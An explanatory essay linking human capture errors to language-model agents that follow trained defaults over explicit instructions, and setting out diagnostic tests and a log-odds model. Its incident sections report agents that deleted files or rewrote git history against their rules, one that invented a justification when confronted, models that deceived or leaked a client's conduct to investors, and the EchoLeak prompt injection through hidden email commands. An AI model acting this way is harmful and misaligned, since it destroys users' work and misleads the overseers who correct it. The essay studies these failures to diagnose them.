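# When Learned Defaults Override Explicit Instructions in Language Model Agents

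## Slips, lapses and capture errors in people, and defaults in language models

In a capture error, a more practised or more frequent routine replaces the one a person meant to carry out. William James gave the classic example in 1890. He described absent-minded people who went to the bedroom to change for dinner but undressed and got into bed, because their bedtime routine began with the same steps.

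Language models make the same kind of error. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. The surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, users changed the riddle to say that the surgeon was the boy's father, and several widely used models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

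In both cases, a familiar opening led to the familiar ending, although a different ending was right this time. For a model, the familiar ending is its default, which is what its training leads it to do when no instruction settles the matter. A specification is an explicit statement, in the prompt or in a file given to the model, of what it must or must not do. The model makes an error when the two conflict and it follows the default. The harm is greater when the model is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over many steps, because it can repeat the error across a whole set of invoices or a code base before anyone checks.

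Psychologists have studied the human version of this failure for decades. They distinguish it from forgetting, bad planning and deliberate rule-breaking because the four have different causes and remedies.

### Reason's four kinds of failure

James Reason, the British psychologist whose categories of error most safety professions now use, became interested in the subject after making an error himself. In *A Life in Error* (2017), he recounts making tea in the early 1970s when his cat began howling to be fed. He opened a tin of cat food and put a large spoonful into the teapot. He did both tasks out of habit, the teapot and the cat's bowl were both ready to be filled, and the cat distracted him just when he should have added the tea leaves.

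In *Human Error*, Reason (1990) defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its intended outcome for some reason other than chance (quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course). In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), he sorts errors by asking three questions in order. The first is whether the person intended to act. A driver who runs a red light because a wasp has just stung him has moved involuntarily, so he has not made an error. The second is whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the failure is a slip or a lapse. The third is whether the planned actions achieved the intended result. If they did not, the plan was at fault, and the error is a mistake.

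A slip is an error of execution, in which a person has the right plan but carries out a different action. A lapse is an error of memory, in which the person loses the intention before carrying it out. *What do family physicians consider an error?* reports Reason's contrast between the two in its survey of medical definitions: slips are observable and come from failures of attention, whereas lapses are internal. Reason's medical examples are a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 (a slip) and a nurse who gives a dose late (a lapse). A doctor who picks the wrong formula to adjust a drug for a patient with kidney disease has made what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, because the doctor had a rule and misapplied it. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake, because the doctor had no rule to apply.

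A violation is a deliberate departure from a known rule. The Health and Safety Executive scheme behind *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, developed in Britain, likewise distinguishes intentional violations from unintentional errors. But Reason notes that failing to follow a standard operating procedure can be both an error and a violation.

Under the 1990 definitions, a slip counts as a slip even if the plan behind it was bad, so a single episode can contain both a bad plan and a failure to carry it out correctly.

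Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, distinguishes slips from other failures to do what one intended. Someone who means to take out the rubbish but settles on the couch with a book may have changed their mind. A pedestrian lost in thought who fails to notice the green light never starts to carry out the intention. A novice gymnast who tries a first cartwheel and produces a handstand lacks the skill. In a slip, the person still holds the intention and the action is routine, but they perform the wrong version of it. The intention still partly shapes what they do, as when someone pours orange juice on cereal but gets the right bowl.

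### How a habit takes over an action

Reason acknowledges that sorting errors by intention reveals little about the underlying processes. Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, described those processes in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He had examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection.

Norman's basic unit is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct a stretch of behaviour. An intention is the highest-level schema, which he calls the parent. Forming the intention to drive home activates the parent schema, which activates child schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each child schema runs when conditions in the world or in the action so far match its trigger conditions well enough. A highly active schema needs less of a match than a weakly active one. In a skilled activity, the person specifies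 only the parent schema, and the rest proceeds without supervision except at a few choice points.

Norman's example is a drive to the fish store. The route is almost the same as his route home, so he stores it as a deviation from the home route, with a schema that has to trigger at one junction. If that schema is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he stays on the home route and arrives home without fish.

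A capture error requires an intended routine that shares some actions with a stronger one. A routine grows stronger the more often and the more recently a person has performed it. One of Norman's informants, counting pages at a copying machine after some days of card games, went "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Calvin University's *Human Error* course notes give an example from the text editor vi, in which typing `:w` saves a file and `:wq` saves it and quits. Users who only want to save find that they have also quit. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a habit displacing a whole goal rather than a single action, as when a person opens a browser to pay the bills, sees the email and starts answering it.

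Norman distinguishes capture errors from several related errors. In a data-driven error, something the person sees triggers the wrong action, as when people in the Stroop task try to name the ink colour but read the printed colour word instead. In a description error, the intention is too vague to pick out one object, as when someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. Norman cautions that most slips have several causes and that some of his examples fit more than one category.

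The fish-store drive shows that these categories are hard to separate. Norman classifies forgotten intentions as slips, calling them a "loss of activation", whereas Reason would call them lapses. The driver who arrives home without fish may have forgotten the intention altogether by the time he reached the junction, or he may have held it the whole way, but too weakly to override the habit. A passenger watching him couldn't tell which had happened.

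Norman also explains why people catch some slips at once and others never. To catch a slip, a person has to compare what they did with what they intended, and do so at the right level. A driver in his collection wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked for the window instead. The driver repeated the request several times without noticing the error, presumably because the speech was being checked only for pronunciation. Mistakes are even harder to notice. Reason observes that people can compare a slip with their own record of what they meant to do, but they have no record of what the ideal plan would have been.

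### What attention can and cannot do

To explain how people can depart from automatic habits, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed two levels of control in *Attention to Action*, a report that became a much-cited book chapter in 1986. The lower level, called contention scheduling, is enough for most of daily life. At this level, active schemas compete for control of action. Each schema's activation value depends on input from its parent schema, how well the current situation matches its triggers, the person's longer-term motives, and inhibition from rival schemas. A schema takes control when its value passes a threshold.

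The upper level is supervisory attention. People need it to plan, troubleshoot, handle new or dangerous tasks, and overcome a strong habit or resist temptation. It can raise or lower activation values, but it cannot choose the action directly. When attention moves elsewhere, the values return to what they were.

In an example with invented numbers, the schema for the home route has an activation of 0.8 at the junction, and the schema for the turn to the fish store has 0.5. Attention adds 0.4 to the turn, raising it to 0.9, so the driver takes it. If a passenger asks a question just before the junction, the turn loses the added 0.4 and the driver heads home. One of the two authors reports that he had decided to leave the rest of a very rich dessert, but his attention lapsed briefly and "the cake got eaten".

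It also follows that a person can pay full attention and still produce an unintended response. Norman and Shallice explicitly predict that if a stimulus triggers its response strongly enough, that response will win even when the person is deliberately attending to something else. They count the Stroop task as a case. Patients with frontal lobe damage show a more severe form. When asked to sort cards by one feature and then by another, they tend to keep sorting by the old feature even after the examiner tells them that they are wrong.

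### Strong but wrong

Reason describes the typical result as "strong-but-wrong", meaning that the person performs a well-established action that belongs to another occasion. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. It struck a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker, and everything he did would have been correct in his usual bus.

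Reason's general explanation is under-specification. Correct performance needs certain mental processes to be complete, but inattention, forgetting, missing knowledge or ambiguous evidence can leave them incomplete. He argues that in each case the mind responds in much the same way and "defaults" to something "frequent, familiar and appropriate for the context". Two biases shape this response. It tends to resemble salient features of the situation, and when several responses fit, the mind tends to produce the one it has used frequently.

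A children's game he describes resembles the altered riddle. Players answer several questions whose answers rhyme (oak, croak, joke, cloak, smoke). The next question is "What do you call the white of an egg?", and most people say "yolk". The rhymes have primed the sound, "yolk" is strongly associated with "egg", and the technical answer, "albumen", is a rare word. The other correct answer, "the white", is in the question itself, where people seldom expect to find an answer.

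Michael Freed and Roger Remington of NASA put a similar idea into a computer model of human operators. *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* explains habit capture as a failure to spend limited mental resources on retrieving a relevant fact from memory. The person then relies on an implicit default assumption, and makes an error whenever that assumption is false. The Welsh driver fits this account well, because failing to recall that his bus was a double-decker would have been enough to cause his error, even if he never believed it was a single-decker.

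Under-specification helps predict what the wrong action will look like but does little to explain why it happened, because the term covers so many different shortfalls. Reason raises this problem with his own account in *A Life in Error*, noting that slips and mistakes often look alike, though one would expect them to look different if they had separate origins. A family doctor who diagnoses influenza during an epidemic, in a child who has meningitis, has also produced a strong-but-wrong response, but it is a mistake rather than a slip because the doctor did exactly what he or she planned to do.

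### When slips happen

Slips are hard to study in a laboratory because they are infrequent and people under observation tend to pay attention. Reason therefore asked volunteers to keep diaries in two studies, which Clark (2007) summarises in *Inducing Slips of Action*, a University of Waterloo thesis. In the first study, 35 volunteers recorded 433 occasions, about twelve each, on which they did something other than what they had intended. In the second, 63 volunteers also answered questions about their state of mind and surroundings at the time.

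Slips were most frequent in highly practised activities, and many volunteers said they had been acting largely automatically. Slips peaked just before noon and between five and seven in the evening, the busiest parts of the day. Most happened when the person had to decide how to proceed, such as after adding cream to coffee and before adding sugar.

That last finding has a rival interpretation. Botvinick and Bylsma, whose experiment Clark describes, had people make fifty cups of coffee and interrupted them at different moments. Interruptions in the middle of an action disrupted performance more than those near its end, close to the next decision. Botvinick and Bylsma concluded that people hold a representation of the whole task throughout, and that a disturbance can degrade it at any time. The goal may therefore already be degraded when a person reaches a decision point, whereas Reason attributes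 the error to a failure to check the goal there.

About 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips, by the figure in Reason's 2008 chapter, are strong habit intrusions, his name for capture errors. He lists four situations that invite them:

- a new goal requires a departure from an established routine;
- changed local conditions require a modification of a familiar sequence;
- a person enters a familiar place without much purpose in mind;
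- the surroundings contain features of some other, highly familiar setting.

The first two describe rather exactly what a specification does when it conflicts with a default.

In a later and larger diary study, *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, with wide variation between people (a standard deviation of 4.9). The number of slips did not correlate with how stressed they felt. Reason says that stressors such as fatigue, fear, heat and noise make errors more likely, but a person's general sense of stress over a week differs from noise at the moment of acting.

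Norman refused to publish percentages for his own collection because observers choose what they record. Habit intrusions are conspicuous and make good stories, whereas an omission often leaves nothing to notice, particularly if the person has also forgotten the intention. Reason himself expects omissions to be the most frequent type of error. The 40 per cent is therefore best read as a share of the slips that people noticed, and it probably under-counts lapses. Memory diaries suggest that lapses are common. In *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, 2,018 people aged 25 to 91 reported them on about 40 per cent of days.

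Experiments avoid the problem of selective recording by creating the conditions for a slip. Clark taught 30 students a sequence of hand movements, with arrows as cues, until they knew it well, and then altered some of the sequences. The students made numerous slips, most of all when the alteration changed the movement itself and not just the position of the arrow. They were not simply trading accuracy for speed, and those who slipped more in the laboratory also reported more attention failures in daily life. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, used the same idea to study a habit formed in daily life. They gave participants a cover for their home key and several weeks later swapped it for a cover that had been on another key. The procedure controlled for how often people had repeated the action and how motivated they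 were.

Habit usually matches what people intend to do, so it isn't a defect in itself. Capture errors come from the cases where the two conflict. Benjamin Gardner and colleagues messaged 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week, asking what they were doing and why. *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time*, in BBC Science Focus, reports that habit triggered 65 per cent of the actions and that 76 per cent were in line with the person's conscious goals.

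### Where a model's defaults come from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its education, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. They adjust its internal parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is the average over the text of

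−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability that the model gave it. For any one context the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in which the different continuations occur. Suppose a certain opening appears 1,000 times in the training text, 970 times with one ending and 30 times with another. The best possible prediction gives the first ending a probability of 0.97. Which ending is right on some later occasion does not enter into the calculation.

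Some patterns are far more common in training text than others. Famous riddles appear thousands of times in their standard form and hardly ever with a twist. American date formats outnumber others on much of the English-language web, and some programming libraries appear in far more code than their competitors. Most long passages never recur word for word, so the model has to predict from similar ones. The altered surgeon riddle, for example, shares nearly all its words with the original. Training therefore makes a model's predictions depend on similarity and frequency, the two influences that Reason found behind human errors.

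Developers then fine-tune the model. They train it on example conversations that show good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make responses more probable if they score well with human raters, another model or an automatic test. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, which is the main thing that counteracts its defaults. But most of the example answers are conventional, and most of the training problems mean what they appear to mean, so fine-tuning also strengthens some old defaults and adds new ones, such as frequently using bulleted lists or laying out software projects in a habitual way.

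Default strength is the probability that a model gives its default response when no instruction opposes it. A model that writes dates month-first 99 times in 100 when nobody has asked for a format has a strong default, and one that does so 55 times in 100 has a weak one. Most defaults, like most human habits, are useful, because a person who asks for a letter without further detail wants the usual sort of letter.

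The comparison with people has limits. Events outside a model's input can't distract it, and it computes essentially the same probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. It also has no intention that an outsider can observe directly, so it is unclear how far Reason's questions apply to it.

### How instructions reach an agent

A specification can reach an agent by four main routes. The system prompt is text that the company or developer deploying the model places before the conversation, often where the user cannot see it. The user message is what the person types. An instruction file is part of the project the agent is working on and sets out standing conventions, such as which tools to use and which folders to leave alone. Coding agents commonly look for one called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Tool output is what the agent gets back when it runs a command, opens a document, reads an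 email or fetches a web page.

The system prompt, the user's messages and tool output all go into the context window, the text that the model can use when it predicts the next token. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the sources different weight. In general the system prompt outranks the user, and tool output counts as information rather than as a command, since anyone can plant instructions in a web page. This ranking does not settle every case, because a user may well expect the agent to obey a style guide that it opens halfway through a job, even though the guide arrives as tool output.

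Agents also work for a long time between reading an instruction and needing it. Suppose an instruction file tells a coding agent to install software packages with pnpm, a much less common alternative to npm. The agent reads the file at the first step but doesn't need to install a package until the sixtieth. By then the context window may have filled up, and the software that runs the agent may have replaced the earlier history with a summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary left out the line about pnpm and the agent types "npm install", the error is the counterpart of a lapse, because the agent no longer has the instruction. If the line is still there in full, the same command looks much more like a capture error.

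## Deciding what kind of failure occurred

The two possible causes of the wrong "npm install" need different remedies. A more careful summary would help if the agent had lost the instruction to use pnpm, but not if it still had the instruction.

Reading the log rarely shows which kind of failure occurred. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify a known failure inserted into each of a set of successful agent runs. The best model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, named the right kind of failure only 18 per cent of the time. The paper's own system, which breaks a run into steps and checks separately for each kind of failure, was 28 to 54 per cent accurate on these runs.

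Experiments give better evidence. An investigator can change one thing in what the model reads at the failing step, then run the step again. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson investigated models that had deceived, cheated or reported misconduct. They used the models' written reasoning to find possible causes, and found that changing the prompt was by far the most effective way to test those causes. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same work, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can observe the true cause directly.

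### Five questions in order

An investigator should first check whether the model itself produced the wrong output. The harness, which is the program that runs the agent and carries out its commands, can alter what the model wrote, and so can a tool. For example, a spreadsheet may reformat a date on entry. Such a case resembles Reason's example of the driver stung by a wasp.

The investigator also needs the exact text that the model received at the failing step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the prompts, tool results, reasoning and actions, along with the model version and settings, so that others can reconstruct an incident. A single rerun of the failing step isn't enough, because the software usually picks each token at random according to its probability. Thirty reruns will show whether the error is typical or rare.

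The kind of failure depends on whether the specification was in the context when the model acted. If it was there earlier but had dropped out, the failure is a lapse. If the harness never loaded the instruction file, the fault is in the harness. Bi and colleagues likewise distinguish "insufficient context", where the model's input lacks something essential, from "context miss", where the model overlooks something that is still in its history.

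To test whether the model can restate the specification correctly, the investigator copies the run up to the moment before the error and asks, in the copy, what the specification requires for the current item. Asking in the live run would act as a reminder of the rule and spoil the test. If the answer misstates the rule or limits it to some other part of the job, the failure counts as a mistake because the plan itself was wrong.

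To test whether the wrong output is the model's default, the investigator deletes the specification and runs the step again. If the model usually produces the same wrong output, that output is its default. If it produces something else, a learned default is a poor explanation for the failure, and the investigator should look for another kind of slip or a lack of skill.

One check is whether the model complies when the cue that triggers the default, such as the opening of a famous riddle, is removed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and then edits the prompts to explain it. In one conversation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite those parameter names, the function adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`,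 so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named `a` and `b` instead, it did so in 1 of 30.

The renaming identifies the cue but not the kind of failure. Gemma may have misread the function, which would be a mistake, or read it correctly and still written the usual range, which would be a slip. To tell these apart, the investigator first asks for a restatement. Another of their cases is closer to a conflict with a specification. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB prompts, but never for R or JavaScript ones.

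An edit can mislead because it changes several things at once, or because it removes one cue while another sustains the behaviour. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority. The model revealed the problem to investors in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35 per cent, and the rate approached zero only when they also removed several other factors. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the rate notably once other factors were gone. A cue may therefore matter even if removing it alone changes nothing.

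The cue may even be the agent's own earlier output. Aditya and Gerson traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history.

If the model gave a reason for departing from an instruction, the failure is a reasoned departure, the closest thing in a model to a violation. For example, a coding agent might write that it will use npm because the machine does not have pnpm. If the model instead followed another instruction that it ranked higher, the failure is a conflict of instructions, as when an outdated instruction file contradicts the user.

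Written reasoning can also expose a slip directly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that reached the right answer in its reasoning but kept stating a wrong one, apparently because it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer in training. It is harder to show that a model knowingly broke a rule. *Model Incrimination* examines whether Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was going against the user's wishes when it took shortcuts. The researchers found no sign that it did, but confounding factors limited their confidence.

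| What the investigator finds | Kind of failure | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification had dropped out of the context | Lapse | Restore it just before the failing step. The errors should stop. |
| The specification was there, but the model restates it wrongly or misjudges what it covers | Mistake | Reword the specification and leave the cue in place. The errors should stop. |
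| The model restates it correctly, produces the default, complies without the cue and gives no reason | Capture error | Run matched pairs: a familiar task and a version altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. Errors should be concentrated in the altered version and increase with default strength. |
| The model restates it correctly and gives a reason for departing from it | Reasoned departure | Remove the circumstance that the model cited. It should comply. |
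| The model restates it correctly but obeys another instruction | Conflict of instructions | Delete the competing instruction. The model should comply. |

Repeating an instruction just before the failing step is a useful test for a lapse only when combined with a check of the context. The reminder may also help a model that had the instruction all along, just as a passenger's reminder at the junction would help a driver about to take his usual route. A successful reminder therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent had forgotten.

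### An invented log

The log below is invented, as are all the counts that follow it. A company uses an agent to enter invoices in a ledger.

- Step 1: The agent reads an instruction file that includes the line "Write dates day first, with full stops."
- Steps 2 to 40: It enters invoices from British suppliers, with dates such as 17.02.2026.
- Step 41: The harness compacts the history. The summary includes the line about dates in full.
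- Step 58: The agent opens an invoice from a supplier in Chicago, in dollars, with the date March 4, 2026.
- Step 59: It enters the date as 03.04.2026.
- Step 60: It enters the supplier's next invoice, from March 16, as 03.16.2026.

The entry at step 59 is ambiguous. An agent that misread the invoice date as 3 April and then followed the rule would also have written 03.04.2026. Step 60 makes this explanation unlikely, because the same misreading there would require a sixteenth month.

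The investigator repeats step 59 thirty times and gets a month-first date in 21 of them. The line about dates is in the text that the model received, and in copies of the run the model correctly states every time that the rule requires 04.03.2026. Without the line, it writes the month first in 29 of 30 runs, so that order is its default. The investigator then gives the supplier an address in Leeds, prices in pounds and the date "4 March 2026", and the model gets the date wrong in only 1 run in 30. The model also gives no grounds for an exception in its reasoning at step 59, and no other instruction concerns dates, so the failure is a capture error.

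Suppose another company runs a different model on the same job and finds the same 03.04.2026 in its ledger. This time, the summary at step 41 had shortened the rule to "Ledger dates take full stops." It dropped the words "day first," so the failure is a lapse. When the investigator restores those words, 29 of 30 runs write the date correctly. The second company should protect its instructions from compaction, but this would not help the first, because the whole rule was still in its agent's context.

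If the errors had continued after the investigator restored the rule, the agent would have had a capture error as well as a lapse. A third agent might write the same date because the ledger's help page calls for month-first dates for American suppliers, and that would be a conflict of instructions.

Real incidents can be just as ambiguous. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden commands. They could not tell from the public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had told the two apart and followed the commands anyway.

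### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of how agents misuse their access to files. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were problem reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. In 158 of the 290, an agent had done confirmed harm. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

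Zhong and colleagues judged the model to be a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. They assigned more than one cause to many reports. In 130 reports the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 56 it did not follow an explicit instruction. They labelled 38 of these 56 "ignored" and 28 "evicted", meaning that the instruction had left the context, and some reports received both labels.

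Failures to follow evicted instructions are lapses. In one report, an agent's instruction file restricted its use of git, a program that records versions of a project. After compaction, the agent rewrote the project's history without permission. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this problem, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

"Ignored" is a broader label than "capture error". One agent used a git command that its instruction file explicitly prohibited and permanently deleted three days of work. In another case, a user who had written 400 lines of rules reported that the model read and acknowledged them, then broke them. Either agent may have followed a default, but it may also have misjudged what the rule covered, found a reason to make an exception or given another instruction priority. Telling these apart would require rerunning the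 failing step with and without the suspected cue for the default, which can't be done from a written report alone.

The reports also don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a date in the wrong format, which would not count as file damage anyway. The labels are also partly an agent's work, since the researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

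Missing detail is a general problem with public records. Ezell and colleagues note that the existing incident databases lack activity logs, which an investigator would need to see what was in the agent's context. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two such databases. It sorts the agents only into low and high autonomy because the records described details like approval requirements and background execution too inconsistently for finer categories. Zhong's reports are good evidence that users encounter both lost and disregarded instructions, but the ratio of 38 to 28 is weak evidence of which is more common.

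### Whether a model can slip at all

A slip is a departure from what someone intended, and a language model arguably has no intention to depart from. In the Chicago case, the wrong digits were simply more probable than the correct ones. On this view, "capture error" adds a psychological explanation to a description that was already complete. The term could also do harm by leading someone to expect the agent to notice its slip as a person might.

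The plainer description fits every failure in the table, so it doesn't help us choose a repair. The agent that had lost half the rule also produced the more probable digits, yet the two agents need different repairs. To use the idea of intention in a diagnosis, we need to know whether the agent had the right plan and have grounds for thinking it would have carried out that plan if the habit had not intervened. Correct restatement supplies the first, and compliance without the cue supplies the second. Ezell and colleagues similarly treat agents' "cognitive errors" in observation, understanding, decision-making and action as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state behind them.

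Both substitutes have a weakness. Restating the rule when asked shows that a model can retrieve it, but not that the rule influenced the model when it wrote the date. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on agents that hold beliefs they judge unjustified, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach conclusions, and the information available when it assesses itself, all of which can differ.

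A model can comply by accident when the cue is absent. If it sees an address in Leeds, it may write the day first whatever the instruction file requires. The investigator can check by removing the instruction as well as the cue. Suppose the invented agent then writes the month first in 17 of 30 runs, compared with 1 in 30 when only the cue is removed. The instruction clearly has an effect, and the American invoice overrides it. If the figure were 1 in 30 both times, compliance would be no evidence that the model was following the rule.

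The wrong date offers another clue because it still has the full stops that the rule required, just as a person who pours orange juice on cereal still picks the right bowl. With the control, the reply to the objection is enough to choose a remedy. It doesn't show that the model has intentions in any richer sense, but the classification doesn't depend on that.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

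Agents readily explain their errors. The one that deleted three days of work told its user that it gets focused on the problem and skips checking the rules. Another, in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, blamed "my own carelessness", which doesn't identify a cause. In one of Zhong's reports, an agent broke a rule against committing changes, then made up a justification when the user confronted it.

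People explaining a slip can at least compare what they did with their memory of what they meant to do. It is doubtful that models have anything equivalent. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. A model with inside knowledge of itself should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but neither did. Earlier studies disagree on this point, so the question is still open. When the researchers trained models to give full explanations instead, the results were mixed, and some explanations misled capable readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

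A model's stated reasons can also differ from the measured causes of its behavior. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect on Kimi K2.5's disclosures to investors, but the model cited another motive more often than ethical concern.

Even an explanation that admits a fault may reveal little about the model's judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45, then revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. In the basic version of the task, it had stated an average confidence of 88 per cent but was right only 23 per cent of the time, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The study is small, with three answers on one topic, but it shows that a model can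 criticise itself fluently and still have poor judgement.

Asking an agent to restate the specification is still useful, because an investigator can compare the restatement with the instruction file. The agent's claim about what caused an error can't be checked against a text in this way, but it can suggest an experiment. If an agent reports that it skips checking the rules, the investigator can make it reread them before each deletion and see whether the errors stop. Agolli similarly argues that an agent's criticism of its own conclusions can justify further checking without settling whether those conclusions are wrong.

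Inspecting the model's internals does not yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three tools that read the target's internal activity, and it predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than it did from the transcript alone. They therefore advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive only and testing them by experiment where possible.

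## Measuring how strongly a default pulls against an instruction

Capture errors should become more frequent as the default grows stronger. To check this, an investigator needs to measure default strength.

### Three ways to measure a default

The most direct way to measure a default's strength is to delete the instruction and count how often the default response appears. The invented invoice agent wrote the month first in 29 of 30 runs without the line about dates, so its default strength is about 0.97. Thirty runs give only a rough figure, because an agent that wrote the month first 90 per cent of the time would still do so in at least 29 of 30 runs nearly one time in five. If the developer makes token probabilities available, the investigator can get the figure directly from them.

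The count also shows whether a model has a default at all. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements about capitals, authors, company founders and other facts, then asked about the same facts. After reading a false statement about who wrote a book, the smaller models hardly ever gave the true author. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models named none of the authors correctly even without the false statement, so the prompt had no default to override. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, avoid this problem by keeping only the facts that each model already knows. They ask about each fact in two ways, one where the right answer is "yes" and one where it is "no", because models tend to favour "no".

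Another way is to test verbatim recall by giving the model the beginning of a well-known text and asking it to continue word for word. A model that can do this has almost certainly memorized the text in training. The test suits riddles, licences and standard code samples, but not habits such as writing the month first in dates, which come from millions of different texts.

The investigator can also estimate how common a pattern is in ordinary text, using a public collection of web pages such as C4. This measure is indirect because frequency is only a cause of default strength, and it can miss defaults created by fine-tuning. Most developers keep their training text private. Fouilhé and colleagues had to rely on general word-frequency tables, which may not match the models' training text.

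### The log-odds model

A simple model relates default strength to the error rate. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let p be the default strength and q the probability that the default still wins when the instruction is present. Then

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) − s,

where s is the strength of the instruction. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and the instruction lowers it by s.

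Suppose s is 6. The instruction then lowers the default's log-odds by 6, which divides its odds by about 403. A default with a probability of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 0.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.20. A default with a probability of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, and the same instruction reduces its probability to about 0.01.

| Default strength | Odds | Log-odds | How often the default wins against an instruction of strength 6 |
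|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 71% |

The model predicts very different error rates for defaults of 0.99 and 0.999, even though the two look the same over a few dozen runs. It also explains how a single clear instruction can work on nearly every item in a job and fail on the few where the default is strongest.

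In this additive model, an instruction lowers the log-odds by the same amount whatever the default. The counts for the invoice agent allow a rough check of that assumption. On the Chicago invoice, the instruction reduced month-first dates from 29 in 30 to 21 in 30, a drop of 2.5 in log-odds. On the version with a Leeds address, it reduced them from 17 in 30 to 1 in 30, a drop of 3.6. With only thirty runs in each condition, the difference between 2.5 and 3.6 could easily be chance. Finding out would take several hundred runs in each condition.

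There is reason to expect the effects of a default and an instruction to roughly add, because a language model scores each candidate for the next token by summing the outputs of its internal parts. These scores are called logits, and the difference between two candidates' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If some parts supplied the default, others supplied the instruction, and neither group responded to the other, their effects on the logits would add exactly.

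The log-odds model predicts that default strength will make little difference when s is large. With s at 9, a default of 0.80 would win 0.05 per cent of the time and a default of 0.99 would win 1.2 per cent. Default strength also seems to have made little difference in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares facts that language models were more and less certain of. When a single passage contradicted a model's knowledge, four of five models followed the passage 97 to 100 per cent of the time at low certainty and 94 to 99 per cent at high certainty. A useful test of the log-odds model therefore needs tasks on which the instruction fails fairly often.

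### The Riddle Riddle

Altered riddles are such tasks. For *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

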